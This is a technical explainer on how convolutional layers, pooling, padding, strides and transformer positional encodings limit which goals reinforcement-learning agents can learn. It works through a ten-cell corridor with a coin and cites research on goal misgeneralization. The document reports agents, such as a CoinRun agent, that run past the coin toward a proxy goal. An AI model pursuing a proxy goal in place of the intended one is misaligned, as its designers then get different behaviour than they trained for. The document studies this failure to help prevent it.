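# Which Invariances Learned Goals Inherit from Network Architecture

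## Goals, coordinate frames and invariance

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, the reward, when it does what its designers want. The reward it earns in training does not determine what it will do elsewhere. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level, the agent may learn to go to that place, to keep going right, or to go to the coin, and all three earn full reward until someone moves the coin. A neural network makes the agent's decisions, and the network's design, or architecture, affects which of these goals the agent can learn. Some architectures respond in the same way to a scene and to a shifted copy of it, so they cannot learn behaviour that depends on a fixed spot on the screen.

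### Agents, critics and levels

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen, and picks an action. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The return is the total reward from some moment to the end of the episode, usually with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the expected return.

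Many agents consist of an actor, which is the policy itself, and a critic, which estimates the return the actor can expect from the present state. The critic doesn't choose actions, but it guides the actor's learning. As the survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, training compares the reward received with the critic's estimate, and the difference, called the advantage, determines how the actor changes. An action that turned out better than the critic's estimate becomes more likely. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) counts proximal policy optimization (PPO) among the most widely used algorithms. PPO clips the gain that a large policy change can bring, because data from the old policy become less reliable for training once the policy has changed a great deal.

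Much of the evidence on learned goals comes from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built it to find out whether agents learn skills or memorize levels (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In every game, the agent sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left and must get past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese in mazes that range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. Researchers usually train an agent on a limited set of levels, 500 on the hard setting or 200 on the easy one, and then test it on the full range. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and that closing the gap in performance between training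 and unseen levels could take as many as 10,000 training levels.

In this protocol, an unseen level is a new layout from the same generator, so the coin in an unseen CoinRun level is still at the far right. An agent that ignores the coin and runs right will pass.

### Goal misgeneralization

Someone has to move the coin to expose such an agent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and their CoinRun agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. An agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or flails about.

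Langosco and colleagues also defined goal misgeneralization formally, by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of where the agent went and what it did. The first is that the agent pursues some reward function, and p_agt(τ) is the trajectory's probability averaged over a range of candidate reward functions. The second is that a "device", a mechanical rule with no goal, produced the trajectory, and p_dev(τ) is the corresponding average over such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. They tested the definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 both for paths that led to the goal's old position and for paths that followed the goal to its new one. For a policy that could follow only one route and otherwise moved at random, it was 0.07.

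*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition never fixes what counts as low reward, and they concede that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) offer a broader definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, while its behaviour fits some other goal rather than the intended one. They do not require the network to represent a goal internally. "Learned goal" has the same behavioural sense here, meaning the outcome that a trained agent's behaviour steers toward, judged by what the agent does when the situation changes.

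Agents can learn several kinds of goals in navigation tasks. A place goal specifies a location in absolute coordinates, such as "reach the top-right corner of the screen". A direction goal specifies a direction of movement, such as "keep going right". An object goal specifies an object, wherever it is, such as "reach the coin", though the object may not be the intended one. Langosco and colleagues call place goals "location proxies" and direction goals "directional proxies" when they stand in for the intended goal.

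Training can fail to weed out a wrong goal because some levels give no training signal against it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. Adding a few distinguishing levels may not help much. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of a hundred, an agent that ignores it loses at most one per cent of the available reward, so training that stops within one per cent of the optimum can still produce that agent. In a maze game where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained in the standard way kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere.

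That result concerns what can happen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expressly exclude the network's inductive bias from their theorem. The term goes back to Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training data. Architecture is one such basis, and symmetry is the part of architecture that allows exact statements.

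### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant under a transformation g if transforming the input leaves the output as it was:

f(gx) = f(x)

It is equivariant if the output transforms in step with the input:

f(gx) = g f(x)

*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), which studies architectures in terms of symmetry, illustrates invariance and equivariance with examples from computer vision. A program that reports whether a picture contains a cat should be invariant under shifts, since the cat's position doesn't affect the answer. A program that marks the cat's outline should be equivariant, so that if the cat moves ten pixels to the left, the outline does too. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, are equivariant under shifts, and global pooling, which merges all positions into one summary, can turn that equivariance into invariance. Older signal-processing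 textbooks routinely write "shift-invariant" when they mean equivariant.

On the right-hand side of the second formula, g acts on outputs, and it may act on them differently than on inputs. A policy's outputs are actions. If a whole scene shifts sideways, "move right" is still "move right", so for shifts an equivariant policy is an invariant one. If the scene is mirrored, "move left" and "move right" swap. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) use the example of CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The correct response to a pole tipping right is the mirror image of the response to a pole tipping left. They built networks that satisfy this constraint for any parameter values, which shrinks the set of policies that training has to search. These networks learned faster than unstructured ones on CartPole, a grid world and the game Pong.

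Symmetry constraints also limit which goals a policy can hold. Let s be a situation and gs its copy under a transformation g. An invariant policy π must satisfy π(gs) = π(s). If a goal requires different actions in s and gs, no invariant policy can hold it, however the policy is trained. An equivariant policy can hold a goal only if the action required in gs is the transformed version of the action required in s.

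*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) derives the minimum error of a classifier whose invariance conflicts with the correct labels. An orbit is the set of all inputs that a group of transformations connects, and an invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label. It minimizes its error by choosing the label with the most probability in each orbit, and it misclassifies the rest. In one of the paper's examples, an orbit contains two inputs, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, that need different labels, so every invariant classifier has an error rate of at least 0.3.

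All this works by subtraction. Invariance removes goals from the set that a policy can hold. It does not choose among those left.

### Ten cells and a coin

A small example shows how much that leaves open. An agent stands in cell x of a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 10, and a coin lies in cell y. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and the episode ends when it reaches the coin. There are ninety situations in which the agent and coin are in different cells. In training the coin always lies in cell 10, so the agent meets only nine of them, one for each cell from 1 to 9, and the rewarded action in all nine is to move right.

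Four goals agree with that:

- "Go to the last cell" is a place goal. It requires a move to the right in cells 1 to 9 and no move in cell 10.
- "Go right" is a direction goal, and requires a move to the right everywhere, even against the wall.
- "Go to the coin" is the intended object goal.
- "Go to the end wall" is also an object goal, with the wrong object.

Put the agent in cell 6 and the coin in cell 3, and only "go to the coin" sends the agent left.

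Without built-in symmetry, training does not constrain the policy's actions in the other eighty-one situations. Each allows three actions, so 3^81 different policies, about 4 × 10^38, earn full reward in training.

Now suppose that agent and coin can shift together without changing the policy, so that π(x + k, y + k) = π(x, y) whenever both stay inside the corridor. The policy can then depend only on the difference y − x, which gives the coin's distance and side. This rules out "go to the last cell". With the agent in cell 9 and the coin in cell 4, that goal requires a move to the right, but if both shift by one, to cells 10 and 5, it requires the agent to stay. Within ten cells this goal and "go right" differ only in cell 10. The difference matters more in a corridor of fifteen cells, where an agent in cell 12 has to turn back if its goal is to reach cell 10, but continues right if its goal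 is "go right".

"Go right" is compatible with shift invariance because it requires the same action everywhere. In training the coin lies one to nine cells to the agent's right, and shift invariance extends the trained behavior to all forty-five situations with the coin on that side, but not to the forty-five with the coin on the left. For those, a shift-invariant policy can assign any of three actions to each of nine distances, which leaves 3^9, or 19,683, possible policies. These include both "go right" and "go to the coin", so shift invariance rules out nearly all the candidates but doesn't resolve the most important ambiguity, which is between these two goals.

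Requiring the policy to respect reflections rules out "go right". Reflecting the corridor about its middle moves cell x to cell 11 − x, and the policy must then take the mirrored action. For example, the training situation with the agent in cell 6 and the coin in cell 10 becomes one with the agent in cell 5 and the coin in cell 1, where the policy must move left. Shifts and reflections together determine the policy's action in all ninety situations, and the only policy that remains is "go to the coin".

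That outcome depends on the observation containing only an agent and a coin. If the corridor also has a visible end wall at position w, painted red to distinguish it from the wall at the start, shifting or reflecting the picture moves that wall along with everything else, so "move toward w" passes both tests just as "move toward y" does. Training does not separate the two goals either, because the coin lies against the red wall in every training level. "Go to the end wall" therefore remains a possible learned goal. While the corridor's length stays fixed, this goal is very similar to the excluded place goal, because the last cell is the one next to the red wall.

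| Goal | Kind | Agent in 6, coin in 3 | With shift invariance | With mirror equivariance too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the last cell | place | right | ruled out | ruled out |
| Go right | direction | right | possible | ruled out |
| Go to the coin | object | left | possible | possible |
| Go to the end wall (visible) | object | right | possible | possible |

The paint matters because it distinguishes the two walls. If the walls looked alike, the coin were gone, and the agent stood exactly halfway between them, the scene would be its own mirror image. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) proves that the output of an equivariant function has at least the symmetry of its input, so a mirror-equivariant policy could not favor either wall. It could stay put, or go left and right with equal probability.

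The wrong invariance can also rule out the intended goal. If moving the coin alone could not change the policy, the policy would depend only on x, so it could still follow "go right" or "go to the last cell" but not "go to the coin". *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) notes that one cannot tell from invariant features whether things are in the right spatial arrangement, so equivariance is usually more useful inside a network.

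For the optimal policy, we can tell in advance which symmetries are safe. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard result that if a transformation leaves both the reward and the environment's dynamics unchanged, then the optimal policy is equivariant under it and the optimal value, which a perfect critic would output for that policy, is invariant. Shifts and reflections leave the coin reward unchanged because it depends only on whether agent and coin share a cell. The corridor's dynamics are unchanged by reflections but not quite by shifts, since a move that succeeds in cell 9 is blocked by the wall in cell 10.

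Small violations like that one can spread. In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) show that a local breach of symmetry causes errors in the estimated value of nearby states, which further updates carry across the whole environment. They bound the final error by the largest local error multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Cobbe and colleagues used for Procgen, this multiplier is 1,000. The bound is a worst case, but Chang and colleagues also give a grid-world example in which a strictly equivariant policy fails to learn.

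Wang and colleagues call a symmetry correct if the transformed inputs occur and need the transformed answer, incorrect if they occur and need a different answer, and extrinsic if they never occur. Shifts in the training corridor are extrinsic because the coin is at a different distance in each of the nine situations, so no two are shifted copies of each other. A network with shift invariance and one without it can therefore earn identical rewards during training. The symmetry becomes correct or incorrect only when the coin moves, depending on whether the designer wanted the coin or cell 10, respectively.

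### What a network can represent and what it learns

The argument so far has concerned limits on what a policy can represent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such limits "restriction biases" and distinguishes them from "soft inductive biases", which are preferences among solutions that the network can represent and that fit the data equally well. For example, a network in which every pixel has its own weights can still learn a place goal if the training objective penalizes departures from the shared weights of a convolutional network, but the penalty makes this less likely.

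Wilson thinks hard restrictions are unnecessary and often harmful, and has evidence for this. On molecules, a soft preference for rotational symmetry worked as well as a strict constraint. Vision transformers, which have no strict shift equivariance built in, can be more shift-equivariant after training than convolutional networks. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a discussion of language models, likewise argues that hard limits on what large networks can represent matter less than the soft constraints within those limits.

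This evidence is weaker for learned goals. Molecules have rotational symmetry, so the data could confirm the preference. Nine corridor situations with the coin in cell 10 cannot confirm or correct a preference for shift invariance, so whatever preference the network starts with may carry over to the learned goal. Chance also affects which goal is learned. Shah and colleagues describe the typical case as one in which two parameter settings do equally well in training but differ afterwards, and the outcome depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial parameter values. A goal that an architecture permits may therefore appear in one training run and not in the next.

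The observation itself limits which goals an agent can learn. In a fixed view, the agent moves across a stationary world, and the picture contains both x and y. In an agent-centred view, the agent always appears at the same spot and the world moves around it. If no wall is in sight, the picture then contains only y − x, and a policy without memory cannot implement the goal "go to cell 10", however flexible the network. An observation can also include a relation that the network would otherwise have to compute. In Procgen's game Jumper, in which a rabbit looks for a carrot, the screen includes a compass that shows the direction and distance to the carrot. Two agents with the same architecture may therefore learn different goals because their screens differ, so a comparison between architectures needs to use the same view for all of them.

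## What convolution and pooling preserve

The policy in the corridor example had exact shift symmetry, but the networks used to play Procgen games have it only in part. Their convolutional layers are equivariant under shifts, but padding at the borders, strides that shrink the image, and flattening before the final layers can each break the symmetry. Some of these breaks make a place goal learnable again.

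### Sliding a filter along a strip

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, the filter, along its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, which has high values where the input matches the filter. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) gives an example with a strip of ten cells and the filter [1, 0, 1], which adds each value to the one two cells further on.

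| Shift | Input | Filter output | Every second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 1 cell | 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 0 0 2 2 |
| 2 cells | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 0 0 1 1 |

When the input moves one cell to the right, the pattern 1 2 1 2 in the filter output also moves one cell, with its values unchanged. Bulusu, Favoni and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks*, prove the general case. Let f be the input and ψ the filter. The output at position x is

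(f ⋆ ψ)(x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − x)

Shifting the input by t replaces f(y) with f(y − t). Writing y′ for y − t turns the new output into

Σ_y′ f(y′) ψ(y′ − (x − t)) = (f ⋆ ψ)(x − t)

which is the old output, shifted by t. The proof works because ψ depends only on the difference y − x, so the filter has the same weights everywhere. It also needs a strip without ends, and Bulusu and colleagues use one that wraps around.

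Activation functions act on each value separately, so they preserve equivariance, and a stack of equivariant layers is itself equivariant. Pooling layers, which replace each small window with its average or maximum, are also equivariant if the window moves one cell at a time.

### Strides

The window usually moves more than one cell between outputs, and the number of cells it moves is called the stride. The last column of the table shows the effect of a stride of 2. When the input shifts by one cell, the output changes from 0 1 1 0 to 0 0 2 2, which is not a shifted copy. When the input shifts by two cells, the output becomes 0 0 1 1, which is the original output shifted by one cell. For an input shift of t cells and a stride of s, the proof needs the output to shift by t/s cells, which is possible only if t is a multiple of s. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks*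 (2025) shows the same for max pooling. On the strip 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, a window of two with stride 2 outputs 1, 3, …, and after the strip shifts by one cell, it outputs 2, 4, ….

Averaging the strided outputs does not restore shift invariance, since the three outputs in the table average 0.5, 1 and 0.5. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) found such an alternation in VGG-16, an older image classifier. They replaced its flattening step with global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions. This reduced the average relative loss under shifts of up to 50 pixels from 0.09 to 0.05, but a periodic sensitivity to shifts remained, which they attribute to the strides of the earlier pooling layers.

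This leak is minor for learned goals. A stride of s reveals position only up to multiples of s. The usual Procgen network halves the picture three times, giving a combined stride of 8, so shifting a scene by eight pixels only shifts the final maps by one cell, as long as the borders play no part. Strides can make a policy erratic under small shifts, but they alone cannot distinguish the top-right corner from a spot eight pixels to its left. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) describes one remedy, adaptive polyphase sampling, which keeps whichever grid of cells has the most energy, so that the choice moves with the picture.

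### Borders

To centre a filter on a pixel at the edge, a network needs values for the missing neighbours. Most convolutional networks use zeros. This zero padding keeps the output as large as the input, but it also provides information about where the border is.

On a strip of five cells, the filter [1, 0, 0] copies each value one cell to the right. It turns 1 0 0 0 0 into 0 1 0 0 0, but it turns 0 0 0 0 1 into 0 0 0 0 0 because the copy of the 1 would land outside the strip. Global average pooling then gives 0.2 for the first strip and 0 for the second, so the result still depends on the mark's position. Four such layers erase a mark anywhere in the last four cells.

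Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that trained networks can use the image boundary to detect absolute position. They placed the same image patch in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a picture, and a network with a single 5-by-5 filter followed by global max pooling learned to identify the corner perfectly. They then surrounded the picture with increasingly wide black borders. ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, still classified the position with 128 pixels of border on every side, while a network with a receptive field only 33 pixels wide failed when the patch was far from the edge.

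Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found that networks trained only to classify objects also encode position. They froze two such networks and trained a small read-out to predict each pixel's horizontal coordinate from their features. The rank correlation with the true coordinate was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the read-out was applied to the raw image. On plain black images, where the border is the only cue to position, ResNet-152 reached 0.99. With features from a single block of VGG-16, the correlation rose from 0.10 for the first block to 0.66 for the fifth, which is consistent with position information starting at the border and spreading inward layer by layer. Removing VGG-16's padding lowered its overall correlation from 0.74 to 0.38.

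Padding still leaks information about position in recent models. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) reports that one group of units in a model of neural responses to visual stimuli got its activity pattern from padding artifacts, and that the group disappeared when the analysis sampled only the centres of the feature maps. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) reports that in convolutional networks that generate images, the padding zeros in a pixel's neighbourhood let the network treat interior, edge and corner patches differently.

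Another of Kayhan and van Gemert's experiments comes closest to the problem of the coin. Each image contained a red and a green block, and the task was to say which was on the left. In training, both blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was, so height predicted the answer just as well as the order of the colours did. The test swapped the heights. All the networks had four convolutional layers and global max pooling, and differed only in how they treated the border.

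| Border treatment | Accuracy, heights as in training | Accuracy, heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding (the image wraps around) | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution (extra zeros, so that every weight meets every pixel) | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the networks in the first two rows had mostly learned height. The last two treatments removed height as a cue, and those networks learned the order of the colours, though less accurately. These were small classifiers on artificial images, not agents. Still, with the training data fixed, one architectural detail determined whether a network learned a place or a relation between objects.

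The first row seems to contradict *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), which reports that position cannot be encoded without padding. Both can be right, because position can leak through individual output values or through which responses are missing from the map. Without padding, each output value depends only on the pixels beneath the filter, so no single value carries information about its location. But the filter also never extends past the edge, so some of its weights are never applied to the outermost pixels. The response to an object near the edge can therefore be missing from the map, which changes the result of global pooling.

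### The Impala-CNN and its flattening layer

Researchers who train agents on Procgen typically use the Impala-CNN, which Espeholt and colleagues introduced in 2018. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as three blocks, each with a convolutional layer, a max-pooling layer with stride 2, and two residual blocks. Each residual block has two convolutional layers and adds their output to their input. The network therefore has fifteen convolutional layers, all with 3-by-3 filters. The three blocks produce 16, 32 and 32 feature maps, and each halves the width and height, from 64 pixels to 32, 16 and then 8.

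The convolutional part of the network outputs 32 maps of 8 by 8 cells. Flattening turns them into one list of 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 numbers, and a fully connected layer links every number to each of 256 units. The actor uses those units to compute scores for the 15 actions, and the critic uses them to estimate the return.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen convolutional layers | | 97,600 | 15.6% |
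| Layer after flattening | 2,048 × 256 + 256 | 524,544 | 83.8% |
| Actor | 256 × 15 + 15 | 3,855 | 0.6% |
| Critic | 256 + 1 | 257 | under 0.1% |
| Total | | 626,256 | |

More than four fifths of the parameters therefore sit in the one layer that has separate weights for each place. Let F(c, p) be the value of map c in cell p. Before its activation function, a unit after flattening computes

h = Σ_c Σ_p W(c, p) F(c, p) + b

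If a feature map marks the agent's position, a place goal can be represented by a single unit. A unit with positive weights on that map's top-right cells and zero weights everywhere else responds exactly when the agent is in the top-right corner.

Separate weights also limit what the network can transfer between positions. A weight whose input is always zero gets no gradient and stays at its random initial value. If a feature map responds only to coins, and no coin appears in the left half of the screen during training, the weights on the left half of that map stay random. The network's response to a coin there is then arbitrary, however well it responds to coins on the right.

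### Global average pooling

With global average pooling, the same unit computes

h = Σ_c w(c) · (1/64) Σ_p F(c, p) + b

This is the flattening formula with W(c, p) restricted to w(c)/64 in every cell, so a flattening network can represent everything a pooling network can, but not the reverse. The layer shrinks from 524,544 parameters to 32 × 256 + 256 = 8,448, and the whole network to 110,160. A coin on the left contributes the same to h as a coin on the right, provided the coin's map has the same total in both cases.

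That is also the cost. If one map marks the agent with a single 1 and another marks the coin in the same way, both averages are 1/64 whether the coin is to the left or to the right of the agent. No later layer can recover the difference, so the network has to compute the relation before pooling, with a filter that covers both objects. On a strip, with agent map a and coin map c, the new map

r(t) = max(0, a(t) + c(t + 1) − 1)

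equals 1 where the coin lies directly to the right of the agent, and 0 everywhere else. On a strip of ten cells its average is 0.1 wherever the pair stands, and 0 if the coin is on the agent's left.

For a distant coin, the filters have to reach further, and in the Impala-CNN they do. Each 3-by-3 layer widens their reach by two cells, and a cell's width grows from one pixel to two, four and eight as the picture shrinks. The total is at least 127 pixels, about twice the width of the screen. The last convolutional layer can in principle relate any two objects on the screen, though training must still produce weights that do so. The same reach can also carry border information to every part of the picture.

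Because of that border information, pooling alone does not rule out place goals. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) put small photographs on a black grid and trained a network ending in global average pooling to name the occupied cell. It was 100% accurate on 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 grids, both with zero padding and with two kinds of padding that repeat pixels from the image. Different maps in the network responded to different places, so the averages still showed which cell was occupied. A comparison network in which the researchers randomly shuffled the order of the averages was only 21% accurate on the largest grid with zero padding.

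A network can come much closer to exact invariance if it also avoids strides. Mouton and colleagues trained a three-layer network with no subsampling and a final global average pooling layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Shifting the photographs within a black margin changed 0% of the network's top predictions. The margin had the same value as zero padding, so the border probably provided little information about position. Invariance is harder to achieve on a game screen with scenery up to its edges.

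### Fewer examples for shift-invariant goals

Pooling affects how much data a network needs as well as what it can represent. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (Xiao, 2021) compares two convolutional networks that differ only in whether they flatten or pool at the end. If the target function is shift-invariant, the pooling network needs 1/w as many examples to learn it as the flattening network, where w is the size of the pooling window. For the Impala-CNN's final maps, w would be 64. The theorem concerns infinitely wide networks that fit fixed labels in the limit of high-dimensional inputs, so the factor does not transfer directly to an agent of ordinary size that collects its own data. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) derives a similar reduction, by a factor equal to the number of positions, in its guarantees for a one-layer model.

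Xiao finds that pooling reduces the number of examples needed but not the training time. Once data are plentiful, as they may be for agents with large training budgets, pooling and flattening perform equally well. Xiao suggests that flattening may then be preferable, since it can represent more functions.

Bulusu and colleagues tested finite networks on a physics problem with shift-invariant answers, using between 100 and 20,000 training examples. Their fully equivariant design improved as the training set grew, but the strided and flattening designs did not, even with randomly shifted copies of the data added. A few of the strided networks found a good solution, so their design could represent one, but training rarely reached it.

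### Which goals each design permits

In a fixed view, these results sort the three kinds of goals as follows.

| Design | Place goal | Direction goal | Object goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | easy, with separate weights for each cell | easy | possible, but may not carry over to places where the object never appeared |
| Global average pooling with zero padding and strides | possible, through the border | easy | possible if filters relate agent and object before pooling; carries over to new places more readily |
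| Global average pooling, no strides, no border leak | excluded, unless something visible marks the place | easy | possible on the same condition; carries over exactly |

The direction column is the same throughout because, as in the corridor, shift invariance does not rule out "keep going right". The actor can produce this behavior with a single large bias for that action, whatever the convolutional layers compute. If a change to padding, strides or pooling makes an agent less likely to learn to run right, it must do so by making the object goal easier to learn.

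An agent-centred view, such as CoinRun's, changes the other two columns, because each cell of the final feature maps then stands for a position relative to the agent. A single map can show that the coin is to the left, and a flattening layer can read this off directly. Global average pooling discards it unless a filter relates the coin to the agent or to the border. The separate weights that make a place goal easy in a fixed view therefore help with the object goal here. Consistent with this, Trumpp and colleagues found that flattening was competitive mainly in agent-centred games. However, the coin still hardly ever appears on the agent's left in the training data, so the weights for a coin on that side get almost no training.

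## What attention and positional encodings preserve

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image classifiers, start with a much larger symmetry than convolutional networks. Their main operation, self-attention, treats its inputs the same way regardless of order or position, so designers have to add position information, called a positional encoding. The choice of encoding affects which goals a policy can represent and how easily it can represent them.

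### Queries, keys and values

A transformer first turns its input into a list of vectors, the tokens. A token can stand for a word, a patch of an image or, in some agents, an entry in a list of objects. Self-attention multiplies each token x_i by three learned matrices, which produces a query q_i = Qx_i, a key k_i = Kx_i and a value v_i = Vx_i. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key:

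s_ij = q_i · k_j

The output for token i is a weighted average of all the values, in which the weights grow exponentially with the scores:

y_i = Σ_j exp(s_ij) v_j / Σ_j exp(s_ij)

Most implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the key's dimension, which keeps them from getting too large. Token i "attends to" token j if j's weight in this average is large. A layer usually runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices, and then a small network processes each token separately.

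In the ten-cell corridor, let each cell be a token that contains the agent, the coin or nothing. Suppose the agent's query scores 3 with the coin's key and 0 with every other key. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, the coin gets a weight of 20.1/(20.1 + 9) = 0.69, and each of the other nine tokens gets 0.03. These weights are the same wherever the coin lies.

Self-attention is permutation equivariant, meaning that any reordering of its input tokens reorders its outputs in the same way. Suppose the new token i is the old token π(i). The new score between i and j is then the old score between π(i) and π(j). The softmax normalizer and the weighted sum of values both run over all tokens, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect either sum, and the new output i is the old output π(i). *MAST* (Owerko, Vatnsdal et al., 2025) uses this property for teams of robots, which have no natural order.

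Without positional encodings, attention has far too much symmetry for the corridor. All ninety situations consist of the same ten tokens (one agent, one coin and eight empty cells) in different orders. A policy that reads the agent's output token, or the average of all output tokens, must choose the same action in all ninety. Training makes that action "move right", so "go right" is the only goal in the corridor example that the policy can learn.

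### Absolute encodings

The oldest way to encode position is to add a vector p_i to the embedding of the token at position i. *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models* (Li, 2025) describes two versions. The sinusoidal encoding, used in the original 2017 transformer, fills p_i with pairs sin(ωi) and cos(ωi) for a range of frequencies ω. The learned encoding is a table of trainable vectors, one for each position.

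Write M for the product of Q transposed and K. The score then has four parts:

s_ij = x_i·Mx_j + x_i·Mp_j + p_i·Mx_j + p_i·Mp_j

The first part depends only on what the tokens contain. The second part lets the agent's token attend to cell 10 regardless of what is there. The agent's own token also carries the vector for its position, so later layers can implement a place goal such as "move right unless the position is 10" with very little computation and without looking at any other cell.

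A learned table has no trained vector for a position that never occurred in training, and Li concludes that such encodings cannot generalize to longer inputs. Sinusoidal vectors exist for every position. They also contain relative information, because for a single frequency

p_i · p_j = sin(ωi) sin(ωj) + cos(ωi) cos(ωj) = cos(ω(i − j))

An absolute encoding can thus support shift-invariant attention, provided that training finds the right matrices.

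### Relative encodings

In 2018 Shaw and colleagues built the offset between two tokens into the score:

s_ij = q_i · (k_j + r_{j−i})

Here r is a table with one learned vector per offset. Shifting the whole scene doesn't change j − i, so every score stays the same. A later scheme, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), has no table. It gives nearby tokens more weight by subtracting α|i − j| from the score, where α is a slope that designers usually fix in advance.

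ALiBi uses the distance between tokens but not the direction. If the agent is in cell 6 of the corridor and the coin is in cell 10, mirroring the scene puts the agent in cell 5 and the coin in cell 1. All distances stay the same, so the agent's output token does too. A policy that reads this token and has learned to move right in the first scene must also move right in the second, away from the coin. It therefore cannot have the goal "go to the coin".

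### Rotary encodings

Rotary encoding, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, achieves shift invariance without a table of offsets. It treats the query and key as lists of number pairs, views each pair as an arrow in the plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Turning two arrows by the same angle doesn't change their dot product. If R_m is the rotation for position m, then

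(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

and the score depends on position only through the difference n − m.

For example, a single pair of coordinates might rotate by 30° per cell, with (1, 0) as the agent's query and (0, −1) as the coin's key.

| Agent's cell | Coin's cell | Rotated query | Rotated key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | (−1, 0) | (−0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 |
| 3 | 5 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.87 |
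| 6 | 4 | (−1, 0) | (0.87, 0.5) | −0.87 |
| 1 | 8 | (0.87, 0.5) | (−0.87, 0.5) | −0.5 |

Moving the agent and coin together from cells 6 and 8 to cells 3 and 5 rotates both arrows but leaves the score at 0.87. A coin two cells to the agent's left scores −0.87, so the sign shows which side the coin is on. ALiBi can't distinguish the sides because it uses only the distance, which is the same for both.

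The last row shows a weakness. The score for this query and key is sin(30° × offset), which turns negative beyond six cells, so a coin seven cells to the right scores the same as a coin one cell to the left. A slower rotation of 10° per cell keeps the score positive for every coin on the right in a ten-cell corridor. Real networks combine many frequencies, and the slowest should suit the size of the environment. Owerko and colleagues set the longest wavelength equal to the width of their training environment. A shorter wavelength would give distant places the same encoding, and a longer one would include encodings that never occur in training.

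In two dimensions, the usual method rotates half of the pairs by horizontal position and the other half by vertical position. With the same numbers in both halves, a coin two cells to the right and one cell up scores 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37, wherever the agent stands. In general, the positional part of the score is a sum F(Δx) + G(Δy). Attention exponentiates the score, which turns this sum into a product, so one head can still single out one cell.

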